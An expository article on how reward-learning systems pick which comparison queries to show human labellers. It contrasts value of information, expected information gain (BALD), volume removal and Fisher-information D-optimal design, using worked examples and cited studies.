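# Value-of-information proxies for choosing which queries to put to a human in reward learning

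## Reward models, queries and the value of a label

Reward learning trains machine-learning systems on tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule. People judge examples of behaviour, a program fits a function to their judgements, and another program searches for behaviour that scores well under that function. The function, called a reward model, predicts how highly a person would rate a behaviour or a text. Engineers use reward models to train chatbots, summarisers, simulated robots and game-playing agents. Every judgement takes somebody's time, so whoever runs the training has to decide which examples to show people. The ideal rule, according to decision theory, is to ask the question whose answer will most improve the final result. Almost everyone instead ranks questions by a score that is easier to compute, and such scores do not always pick the same question as the ideal rule.

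### Comparisons and the reward behind them

A query is the item a person judges, and a label is the person's answer. Most queries are comparisons. For example, a contractor watches two clips of a simulated robot, or reads two replies to the same prompt, and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

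To turn choices into a reward, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference in reward between the options:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two options. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Training adjusts r to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For text, engineers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Labels can't determine the absolute level of reward, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding ten to every reward leaves every predicted choice the same.

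People also make mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to neural networks that learn Atari games and robot movement by trial and error. They assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is clearly better. Under that assumption, even the clearest query gets the expected answer only 95% of the time (90% plus half of the remaining 10%).

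After a few hundred labels, many reward functions are still plausible. Two of them may agree on every pair judged so far but disagree about behaviour nobody has seen. The posterior is the probability distribution over reward functions given the labels so far. To compute it with Bayes' rule, one multiplies each function's prior weight by the probability that function gives to the label received, rescales the weights to sum to one, and repeats for the next label. This is simple arithmetic for a handful of candidate functions, but nobody can do it exactly for a neural network with several hundred million parameters, so practitioners often train several reward models and use their disagreement in place of the posterior.

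*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), a study of reward models for text summaries, separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more labels, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the answer itself and does not shrink. A reward model may predict a 50% chance that readers prefer one summary to another because its training data held nothing on the topic, or because the summaries are equally good and readers split evenly. The model would learn something from a label in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

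### The loop and its price

Active selection is a loop. A program gathers candidate queries, scores each one with a rule called the acquisition function, and sends the top query or batch to a person to label. The program then adds the new labels to the data, updates the reward model, and scores candidates again, since a query that was informative before the update may now be redundant.

Christiano and colleagues built a system that ran three processes in parallel. In the first, an agent acted in a simulation and adjusted its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more predicted reward. A second process selected pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to contractors. A third refitted the reward model to the contractors' answers as they accumulated. The candidate queries therefore change as the agent improves, which makes choosing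 among them harder than choosing from a fixed list.

In that setting, contractors took three to five seconds over the average query, and whole experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Labelling text takes far longer. Gleave and Irving considered a summarisation project on the scale of 100,000 comparisons and estimated that, at five minutes each, it would take over four years of full-time labour (about 8,300 hours, at 2,080 hours a year). The five minutes is an assumption, but it is sixty to a hundred times as long as the average robot query took. Expert judgement also costs more per minute.

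Hurrying labellers is a poor way to get more labels. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but the resulting model copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler's team attributed this to labellers under time pressure, who favoured copied summaries because copying was a quick guide to accuracy. A project that needed fewer labels could spend more time on each.

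### The value of information

The value of information of a query is the expected improvement in the final behaviour from learning its answer. Write π for a policy, V for the value that the policy really achieves (which depends on the unknown true reward function), and y for the person's answer. Then

value of information = E_y[max_π E(V | y)] − max_π E(V)

Without a query, the best choice is the policy with the highest expected value under the current posterior, and max_π E(V) is that value. If the person answers y, the posterior changes and another policy may become the best. The best policy's expected value is then max_π E(V | y). Nobody knows y in advance, so E_y averages this value over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability under the current posterior. Subtracting max_π E(V) from that average gives the expected value of the query, which cannot be negative because one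 can always ignore the answer.

The quantity is in units of reward, so it can be compared with the cost of asking. Unlike most of the scores that take less computation, it is positive only if some answer to the query would change the choice of policy. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013, first published in 1991) work this out for diagnostic tests in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. If a doctor would treat the patient whether the result was positive or negative, the test is worth nothing, however much it reveals about the disease.

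### Four reward functions and three queries

For example, suppose four reward functions, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and the agent must choose behaviour A or B. A is best under functions 1 and 2, and B is best under 3 and 4. The right behaviour is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Three yes-or-no queries are available, and each function gives a probability of the answer "yes" to each query.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Value of information |
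|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Query 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Query 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Before any query, both behaviours have an expected value of 0.5. A "yes" to query 1 raises the combined probability of functions 1 and 2 from 50% to 95%, so the agent picks A, with an expected value of 0.95. After a "no", it picks B, also with an expected value of 0.95. The query's value of information is therefore 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

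Query 2 gets equally reliable answers. A "yes" leaves functions 1 and 3 with 47.5% each, and the other two with 2.5% each. But A is right under function 1 and B is right under function 3, so each behaviour still has an expected value of 0.5 and the query is worth nothing. Query 3 is also worth nothing, but here the posterior does not change, because every function predicts a 50% chance of a "yes".

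The answer to query 2 reveals something true about what the person wants, but it has no bearing on the choice at hand. A score that does not distinguish query 1 from query 2 will waste labels, and so will one that ranks query 3 highly because its answer is hard to predict. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point about recommender systems, which suggest products or films: "often only a small amount of information is decision-relevant".

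### Why so few people compute it

An example with four functions and two behaviours can be worked out by hand, but in real reward learning, computing max_π E(V | y) requires a complete training run. To score one comparison exactly, a program would have to assume that the person chose the left option, refit the reward model, train a policy on it and estimate what that policy achieves, then repeat the process for the right option. Scoring a thousand candidate comparisons would take two thousand such runs before the person answered any of them.

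*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) describes the same problem with a method for classifiers that Roy and McCallum published in 2001, which retrains the model on every candidate paired with every possible label. Roy and McCallum made it practical only for models that can be updated incrementally with little compute, and even then they needed further approximations.

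For small robot tasks, researchers have come close to computing the actual value of information. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) did the heavy computation beforehand by training functions that give the expected future reward of each action for each task in a family. When the robot is running, a person's answer changes only the weights on the tasks, so no retraining is necessary. The robot takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. In their driving simulator, it chose among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down.

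This shortcut averages over tasks, which is too optimistic where the tasks call for different actions later on, because it assumes the robot will know by then which task it faces. The calculation is also too pessimistic in assuming that the robot will ask nothing more on the current run. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors may offset each other, because a further question would be worth asking in the same places where the optimism is unfounded. The approximation performed well in their experiments, but it depends on a set of pretrained tasks that covers what the person might want, and nobody has such a set for open-ended text.

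The value of a query is hard to estimate even by sampling, because the calculation has an average over reward functions inside a maximum, which is itself inside an average over answers. Each inner average needs its own samples, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a worthless query can look valuable. The amount of computation also grows quickly. Vendrov and colleagues calculate that scoring one comparison takes a number of steps proportional to the number of items times the number of sampled preference functions. With a million items, there are also about 500 billion pairs to score.

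Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that computing the value of a set of observations is, in general, as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem. This holds even in Naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest probabilistic models. They also proved that no fast algorithm can approximate that value within any fixed factor unless P = NP. The proof concerns large sets of observations, so it applies to a labelling campaign of thousands of questions but not to a single yes-or-no question.

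Recent work has weakened at least the objection about nesting. *ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) avoids solving for the best action after every possible set of answers. It jointly trains two networks on simulated data, one that picks the questions and one that maps any record of answers to an action. The objective is then a single expectation, which standard gradient methods can optimize. The method needs a simulator of the answers and a differentiable loss function, and it is simplest when the final action is an estimate or a plain decision. In reward learning the action is an entire policy, and it is much harder to train a network that outputs a good policy for every possible set of labels.

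Even with unlimited computing power, we would still have to specify what V refers to. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) define the value of information as how much updating the reward model improves the agent's performance in its deployment environment. They do not use this measure, because they do not assume knowledge of that environment.

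In the example with four reward functions, the value of each query depends on the choice the agent faces. If the agent must instead choose between behaviour C (best under functions 1 and 3) and behaviour D (best under 2 and 4), query 2 is worth 0.45 and query 1 is worth nothing. If both settings are equally likely, each query is worth 0.225. Someone who does not know which setting the agent will face therefore has good reason to want both answers. This is probably the best argument for scoring queries by how much information they provide in general, and not just by how much they help with one decision.

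The formula also assumes that the agent acts after a single answer, whereas real projects collect thousands. *The Value of Sequential Information* explains that when further observations are available, the first is worth more than its value to the original decision, because it also helps in deciding whether to collect more. Heckerman and colleagues warn that a one-step analysis can reject every test individually even when some pair of tests would be worth its cost.

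The effect can be large. Suppose that query 1 is unavailable and that a fourth query separates functions 1 and 4 from functions 2 and 3, again with 95% reliability. Like query 2, it is worth zero on its own. With answers to both queries, however, the agent can identify the most likely function and choose a behaviour accordingly. For instance, two "yes" answers make function 1 the most likely, so the agent chooses A. It chooses wrongly only if exactly one answer is mistaken, which happens 9.5% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.405.

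Similarly, after one answer to query 1, asking a second person the same question has a one-step value of zero, because a contradiction would only return the agent to an even split. Two more answers are together worth about 0.043 if people err independently, because two contradictions would overturn the first answer. A rule that stops as soon as no single query has value would stop too early here. Krause and Guestrin prove that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns, so picking the best query one at a time is not guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible total, although it is for many other objectives.

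Planning the whole sequence of queries would be optimal, but it is infeasible because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of queries. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step scores fall short of the optimum for this reason, but using them gave lower test losses than existing methods. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which one-step selection did not significantly reduce accuracy. This evidence is limited and comes from another field, but looking one step ahead may well do less damage than the other simplifications, as long as some individual queries have some value on their own.

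### Where the idea came from

The value of information and its most popular substitute are both older than machine learning. Reddy and colleagues credit the value of information to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 work derived rational choice from a set of axioms. An agent that obeys these axioms acts as if it assigned probabilities to states of the world and a loss to each outcome. An experiment can then be valued by how much it improves the agent's decisions.

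In 1956, Dennis Lindley instead proposed judging an experiment by its expected information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the unknown quantity. He had in mind the case "when one's purpose is simply to gain knowledge", as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's rationale did not come from decision theory, and José-Miguel Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification only in 1979. In the general form given by Rossa and colleagues, expected information gain is the value of information for the task of stating probabilities for the unknown quantity and receiving a logarithmic score for them, whereas a person training a robot has a different task.

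David MacKay applied the information-based approach to selecting training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He derived three criteria, each for a different thing one might want information about, and noted that all of them assume the hypothesis space is correct, "which may prove to be their main weakness". The same weakness matters in reward learning. If the reward model can't represent what the person wants, or if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the posterior can concentrate on wrong reward functions. Every score that depends on the posterior then becomes less reliable, including the value of information.

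*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013), which first appeared in 1993, calculates how much a decision maker gains by assessing their own preferences more carefully before acting. It uses the example of deciding where to hold a party. Researchers on preference elicitation later used the same quantity to choose questions for users, and Vendrov and colleagues extend that work. In deep reinforcement learning, Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they would ideally pick queries by expected value of information. They instead used the variance among several reward models, which they called "a crude approximation", and left the ideal method to future work.

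## Expected information gain computed from sampled reward functions

Computing expected information gain takes only a sample of plausible reward functions and some arithmetic, whereas computing the value of information requires training policies. This difference explains much of the popularity of expected information gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes it as the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters.

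### From uncertainty about rewards to uncertainty about answers

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A certainty has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely reward functions has 2 bits. With r for the reward function and y for the answer, the expected information gain is the entropy of r now, minus its average entropy after the answer:

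gain = H(r) − E_y[H(r | y)]

This formula is hard to use directly. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that it requires updating the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query, so half a million comparisons would take a million updates. Each update gives a distribution over possibly many parameters, and estimating its entropy from samples without bias is hard. Their own model, a Gaussian process, has infinitely many parameters, so the formula is not well defined for it. Earlier researchers mostly resorted to Gaussian approximations.

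Both problems disappear if one exchanges the roles of r and y. The entropy of the pair (r, y) equals the entropy of one of them plus the average entropy that remains in the other once the first is known. It doesn't matter which comes first:

H(y) + E_y[H(r | y)] = H(r) + E_r[H(y | r)]

Moving one term from each side to the other gives

H(r) − E_y[H(r | y)] = H(y) − E_r[H(y | r)]

The left side is the information gain. The right side contains only entropies of the answer, which has just two possible values when the query is a comparison. Computing the right side also requires only the current posterior, so we can update the posterior once after each label and use it to score every candidate query.

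Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. A query scores highly if the overall prediction is uncertain (H(y) is large) but each reward function's own prediction is nearly certain (H(y | r) is small), which can happen only if the functions predict different answers. They developed the method for classifiers, then extended it to preferences by treating each pair of items as one input to classify. In their experiments, it compared well even with decision-theoretic methods that were given more information and needed much more computing time.

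In the earlier example with four reward functions, both sides of the identity give the same gain for query 1. The overall probability of a "yes" is 50%, so H(y) is 1 bit. Each function gives one answer a probability of 95%, which leaves an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the gain is 0.714 bits. The direct calculation starts from 2 bits of uncertainty about the reward function. After either answer, two functions have a probability of 47.5% each and two have 2.5% each. The remaining entropy is 1.286 bits, so the gain is again 0.714 bits.

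### The calculation with samples

With more than a handful of reward functions, a program works with a sample of them. For a comparison between a left and a right option, the steps are:

1. Draw M reward functions from the posterior. For small models, a common tool is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each region of the parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability.
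2. For a candidate query, use the Bradley–Terry model to find the probability p_i that each sampled function gives to the answer "left".
3. Average these M probabilities to get p̄, the overall probability of "left".
4. Subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

In symbols,

gain ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_i h(p_i), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

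Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the same quantity as a double sum, which also covers queries with more than two options:

gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_y Σ_i P(y | r_i) log₂[ M · P(y | r_i) / Σ_j P(y | r_j) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability of an answer under function i, divided by that answer's average probability over all the sampled functions. If every function makes the same prediction, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the gain is 0.

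Scoring each candidate comparison requires computing M probabilities, one per sampled function. With 100 sampled functions and 500,000 candidates, the total is 50 million probabilities, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. Each sampled function needs to be evaluated only once per clip, however many pairs include that clip. Drawing the functions takes most of the computation, since the posterior changes with every label.

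Searching for new clips to compare takes much longer than scoring existing ones. In a study with a physical robot arm, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 2020) used an older score and built each query by optimisation. This took about 45 seconds per query, and several participants complained about the wait.

### A tie between a useful query and a useless one

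Query 2 in the example also has an expected information gain of 0.714 bits, because its answers are as reliable as those to query 1 and divide the four reward functions just as evenly. Query 3 has an expected gain of zero, so a query does not score highly merely because its answer is hard to predict. But queries 1 and 2 score the same, even though the answer to query 2 has no bearing on the choice between behaviours A and B.

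Breaking the tie at random would not solve the problem. Suppose the program starts with query 1. If people err independently, putting query 1 to a second person would now yield only 0.167 bits, while query 2 would still yield 0.714, so the program selects query 2 next. Over a long series, it divides its labels about evenly between the two queries, so about half of the labels contribute nothing to the choice between A and B.

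*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for a learner that requests demonstrations instead of comparisons. Maximising information about the reward might mean estimating it precisely in states that the learner already knows to avoid.

The method of Houlsby and colleagues can partly fix this by measuring information about only some parameters and averaging over the rest. Suppose we care only whether the true reward function is one of functions 1 and 2 or one of functions 3 and 4. Query 2 then has a 50% chance of a "yes" in both cases and scores zero, while query 1 still scores 0.714 bits. But the designer must know in advance which parameters matter for behaviour, and a neural network usually has no parameter or group of parameters that corresponds to such a distinction.

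### Volume removal

Before information gain became common in robotics, researchers often used a criterion called volume removal. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose each query to remove as much of the space of reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, their method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively select queries or did not synthesise them.

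The idea comes from Bayes' rule. After the program has multiplied each reward function's weight by the probability of the answer, but before it rescales the weights, their total has fallen from 1 to the average probability of the answer. The loss is the volume removed. If p̄ is the overall probability of "left", that answer removes 1 − p̄ and the answer "right" removes p̄. Weighting each loss by the probability of its answer gives

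expected volume removed = p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This score is largest at p̄ = 50%, where it equals 0.5. If the program shows a person the same clip as both options, every reward function gives each answer a probability of 50%. p̄ is then also 50%, so the pair gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved the same result for any number of identical options.

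All three queries in the example have a p̄ of 50%, so volume removal doesn't distinguish between them:

| | Value of information | Expected information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.45 | 0.714 bits | 0.5 |
| Query 2 | 0 | 0.714 bits | 0.5 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The last column uses the sampled formula that programs optimise. The published proof averages slightly differently, over the answer and the reward function jointly. Under that version, queries 1 and 2 would score only 0.095 and query 3 would still score 0.5, so query 3, the useless one, would rank first outright.

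Volume removal makes sense if people never err. Each reward function then predicts one answer with certainty, so H(y | r) is zero and the information gain is H(y). Like 2p̄(1 − p̄), H(y) peaks at an even split and falls on either side, so the two criteria rank comparisons in the same order. They diverge when some queries have noisier answers than others. Houlsby and colleagues criticise an older method, maximum entropy sampling, for the same reason. It was designed for measurements that all have the same noise, where the second term is constant and can be dropped. In classification, it can repeatedly select points near the decision boundary or in regions where the answers are mostly noise.

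Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), argues that this flawed criterion produces good results "not despite the local optima, but thanks to them". A search over possible trajectories rarely finds the global maximum and instead stops at a pair of clips that scores better than its close neighbours. Such a pair may well be informative. If this is right, a better optimiser could make the queries worse.

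### Why high-scoring questions tend to be easy

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with volume removal using a household robot that is learning how fast to move when it picks up a plate. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one the person prefers. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would divide this range in half, but nobody could see the difference between those speeds.

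Information gain handles this case through its second term, E_r[H(y | r)], which measures how unsure people would be of their own answers. Suppose that half of the reward functions score the left clip higher by a certain gap and the other half score the right clip higher by the same gap. Whatever the size of the gap, the two answers are predicted to be equally likely and the expected volume removed is 0.5. But with a gap of 0.1, people choose their preferred clip only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and the answer yields 0.0018 bits. A gap of 1 yields 0.16 bits, and a gap of 3 yields 0.72 bits, about 400 times as much as a gap of 0.1.

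To score well, a query's options must differ in some way that the program is unsure about but the person is not. A large gap is not enough, because if every reward function predicts "left" with 95% probability, the question is easy but the program learns nothing from the answer, and the gain is zero. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this property to teach a robot about particular features of its behaviour. For each query, the program sets how strongly each feature is assumed to influence the person's answer. Maximising information gain then selects pairs of trajectories that differ in the target features.

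The choice model predicts ease in this sense. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is easy if the difference in reward is large, even if the clips are long or the person has to weigh several things at once. Bıyık and colleagues say the main limitation of the approach is that it relies on such a model.

### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks. One was an abstract linear system with six state variables. In the others, a car drove near another vehicle, a robot tossed an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a mobile robot with one arm) reached for a target among obstacles. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance to the other car, and the algorithm learned the weights.

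For each task, the researchers drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated a person with each set. The program chose its queries from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated from random actions. The researchers measured progress by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior. Alignment is 1 if the true and sampled weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It rose faster on all four tasks when the program chose queries by information gain, whether or not the simulated people could answer "about equal". The result also held on three tasks when the program optimised over all possible trajectories instead of a fixed pool.

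These simulations favour information gain because the simulated people answered according to the choice model that the score assumes. The simulations also measure alignment, which reflects how well the program knows the weights, not how well the robot behaves. A label that helps estimate an irrelevant weight improves alignment as much as any other label, so the test can't detect the kind of waste in query 2.

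The simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to queries chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially among the early queries. They gave only slightly fewer wrong answers with information gain than with random queries, which suggests that the gap between the first two methods arose mostly because volume removal picked unusually hard questions.

The user studies are better evidence. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 queries, 15 from each method, in a random order that hid which method each query came from. After each query, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice had been and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

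Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs in the driving and tossing tasks, but not with the physical robot. At the end of these two simulated tasks, they also watched an optimal trajectory for each method's learned reward. On average, they preferred the one from the information-gain method (p < 0.05).

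That final comparison is the study's closest measure of value, since it is based on behaviour and real answers. But it used only 15 people and two simple tasks, and it compared information gain with a criterion that had a known defect. It also does not show how many labels information gain saves over random choice.

Tests with neural reward models give some further support for information gain. Zhou and Biyik tried three scores for choosing queries on 12 simulated control tasks, with five ways of representing uncertainty and a budget of 60 queries. Information gain was the only score that did at least as well as random selection with all five.

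In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that choosing the most informative query at each step would come within a fixed factor of the best possible sequence of queries, because information gain has diminishing returns for a set of queries fixed in advance. In their 2020 article, they acknowledge that this property does not carry over to queries chosen based on earlier answers, so the guarantee does not hold. They add that the corresponding guarantee for volume removal has little bearing on learning, because it concerns weights before rescaling.

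### Errors from small samples

The sampled score is the exact expected information gain for a slightly different problem, in which the M sampled functions are the only possibilities. With 100 functions, the difference is usually small. But there may be only a few samples when each one is a separately trained neural network. Zhou and Biyik used five for their ensembles, as is common, and 100 for the methods that could generate samples without extra training.

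When query 1 is scored with five sampled reward functions, they split three to two in 62.5% of samples, for a score of 0.69 bits, and four to one in 31%, for a score of 0.49 bits. In the remaining 6%, all five are on the same side, and query 1 scores zero even though it is the best query available. The average score is 0.58 bits, compared with a true gain of 0.714 bits. The score is too low on average because a small sample tends to be more lopsided than the posterior.

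If every score were too low by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Random error combined with a large pool is a greater danger, because taking the maximum over many candidates tends to select those whose scores are too high. For example, if nine-tenths of the posterior predicts a "yes" to a query with 95% probability and one-tenth predicts a "no" with 95% probability, the query is mediocre, with a true gain of 0.30 bits. But five sampled functions will split two against three on about 8% of such queries, which then score 0.69 bits. If the pool holds a thousand of these mediocre queries and ten as good as query 1, on average about 81 mediocre ones and six good ones will tie for first place, and the program will usually pick a mediocre one.

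Drawing more samples quickly fixes this problem. With 100 sampled functions, a mediocre query would reach 0.62 bits only if around 30 of them disagreed with the rest, which almost never happens because the expected number is ten. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of M, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. But extra samples help only if they represent the posterior. If the random walk has explored just one region, or if the trained networks all resemble one another, the sampled functions agree too much and the scores are too low, however many samples there are.

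### Recent estimators

Statisticians who design physical experiments have a harder version of this problem. An experiment's result may be a list of continuous measurements, so a program can't add up the entropy over two possible answers. The usual method, nested Monte Carlo, simulates many results. For each one, it averages the result's probability over a second sample of parameters, then subtracts the logarithm of that average. The logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, so the estimated gain comes out too high. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* and *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, both from 2026, analyse this bias and report that it vanishes only as the inner sample grows without limit.

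The method is also slow. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, by the convergence rate reported in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026). *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (2026) notes that multilevel methods, which combine many rough estimates with a few accurate ones, need only about four times as much. An ordinary average has the same rate, and so do estimates for comparisons, because the sum over the two answers is exact. The more elaborate estimators become relevant when there are too many possible answers to list, as with twenty comparisons scored as a batch, which have over a million patterns of answers.

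Dinkel and colleagues also study a version of nested Monte Carlo that needs less computation because it uses the same sample of parameters for both averages, as the formula for comparisons does. They find that it underestimates the gain and makes good and bad experiments look more alike. They instead leave each parameter set out of the average it is compared with. The remaining bias is upward and usually exaggerates the differences between experiments, which makes the best one easier to identify.

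With very few samples, the leave-one-out remedy gives odd results. If five functions split two against three on query 1, the score is 1.03 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry more than one bit. A split of one against four scores 0.96. Averaged over samples, the score is 0.95 bits, which is further from the true 0.714 than the original formula's 0.58. Both versions still rank the most even split first, so they would choose the same query here. The inflated score would matter more to a program that weighs the gain against the burden of asking.

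Two other techniques from the same work are easier to transfer. The first is to evaluate all candidates with the same random draws, so that their errors partly cancel in the comparison. Programs for reward learning already do this if they score the whole pool with one set of sampled functions. The second is to limit computation to candidates that could still turn out to be the best. The algorithm starts with a small sample and repeatedly estimates the probability that the current best candidate is better than each of the others. It drops a candidate once that probability has exceeded 99% three times in a row, and then draws more samples for those that remain.

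In a test with ten possible experiments, the best of which was 5% more informative than the runner-up, the algorithm found the best one in all 1,000 runs. Without elimination, the less computationally demanding nested method needed about 100 times as many model evaluations to become equally reliable. For linear rewards, drawing a few hundred more functions is simpler than using elimination. Elimination would save more where each sampled reward function is a large network that takes a lot of computation to rate a single clip or text.

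## Fisher information and optimal design

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a single matrix can replace the sample of reward functions. Liu and colleagues describe the common case for text, in which a language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers φ (768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B) and the reward is w·φ, where w is a list of weights. If φ stays fixed, fitting w to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences. Statisticians have long studied which data to collect for such regressions, under the name of optimal design.

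### The information in one comparison

Write Δφ for the features of the left response minus those of the right one. The reward gap is then w·Δφ, and p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer "left". With y = 1 for "left" and y = 0 for "right", the log-probability of an answer is

log P(y) = y(w·Δφ) − log(1 + e^(w·Δφ))

Its slope with respect to w is (y − p)Δφ. Differentiating again and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information of the comparison:

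information = p(1 − p) ΔφΔφᵀ

This matrix measures how sharply the log-probability curves as the weights change. ΔφΔφᵀ contains the products of all pairs of feature differences. It is zero in every direction perpendicular to Δφ, so an answer gives no information about the weights in those directions. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer, which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.045 at a reward gap of 3. The formula does not depend on the answer y, so a program can compute the information before anyone answers.

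Fisher information adds up over comparisons. If the prior is Gaussian, the posterior is roughly Gaussian with covariance Λ⁻¹, where Λ is the sum of the inverse prior covariance and the Fisher information from every label so far.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of Λ, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)ΔφᵀΛ⁻¹Δφ, so the score of a candidate is

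D-optimal score = log(1 + p(1 − p) ΔφᵀΛ⁻¹Δφ)

Here ΔφᵀΛ⁻¹Δφ is the variance of the predicted reward gap. A comparison scores highly if its answer is hard to predict and the program's estimate of the gap is uncertain. Two identical responses have a Δφ of zero and score zero, so this criterion avoids the flaw of volume removal. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates the first condition with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

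### Half the score as an estimate of information gain

The entropy of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the natural logarithm of the determinant of Λ. Half the D-optimal score is therefore the fall in entropy from one label, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and it approximates the expected information gain that we computed from samples in the previous section. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) derives this approximation and shows that several apparently unrelated methods for selecting training data amount to versions of it.

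The table shows how accurate the approximation is when Λ is the identity matrix, so each weight has a variance of 1. The last column gives the expected information gain averaged over the whole Gaussian.

| Δφ | Estimated reward gap | D-optimal score | Half the score (nats) | Gain over the whole Gaussian (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
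| (20, 0) | 0 | 4.62 | 2.31 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

In the first two rows, the approximation is rough but ranks the comparisons correctly. In the third row, the estimate of 2.31 nats (half the score) is impossible, because a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats. The formula uses the curvature p(1 − p) at the estimated weights as if it were the same everywhere. But with Δφ = (20, 0), moving the first weight by one standard deviation changes the reward gap by 20, which makes the curvature practically zero.

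Inflated scores do no harm if the ranking is right, but the last two rows show that the ranking can be wrong. Both comparisons could come from the same pool, with estimated weights of (1, 0). In the last row, these weights give the left response a 99.8% chance of being chosen, so the local score is close to zero. Yet about 16% of the plausible weights favour the right response. The local score ranks this comparison below the one above it, even though its answer would be worth more than three times as much. Kirsch and Gal warn that the Gaussian approximation "can be arbitrarily bad", especially with little data, which is when choosing queries well matters most.

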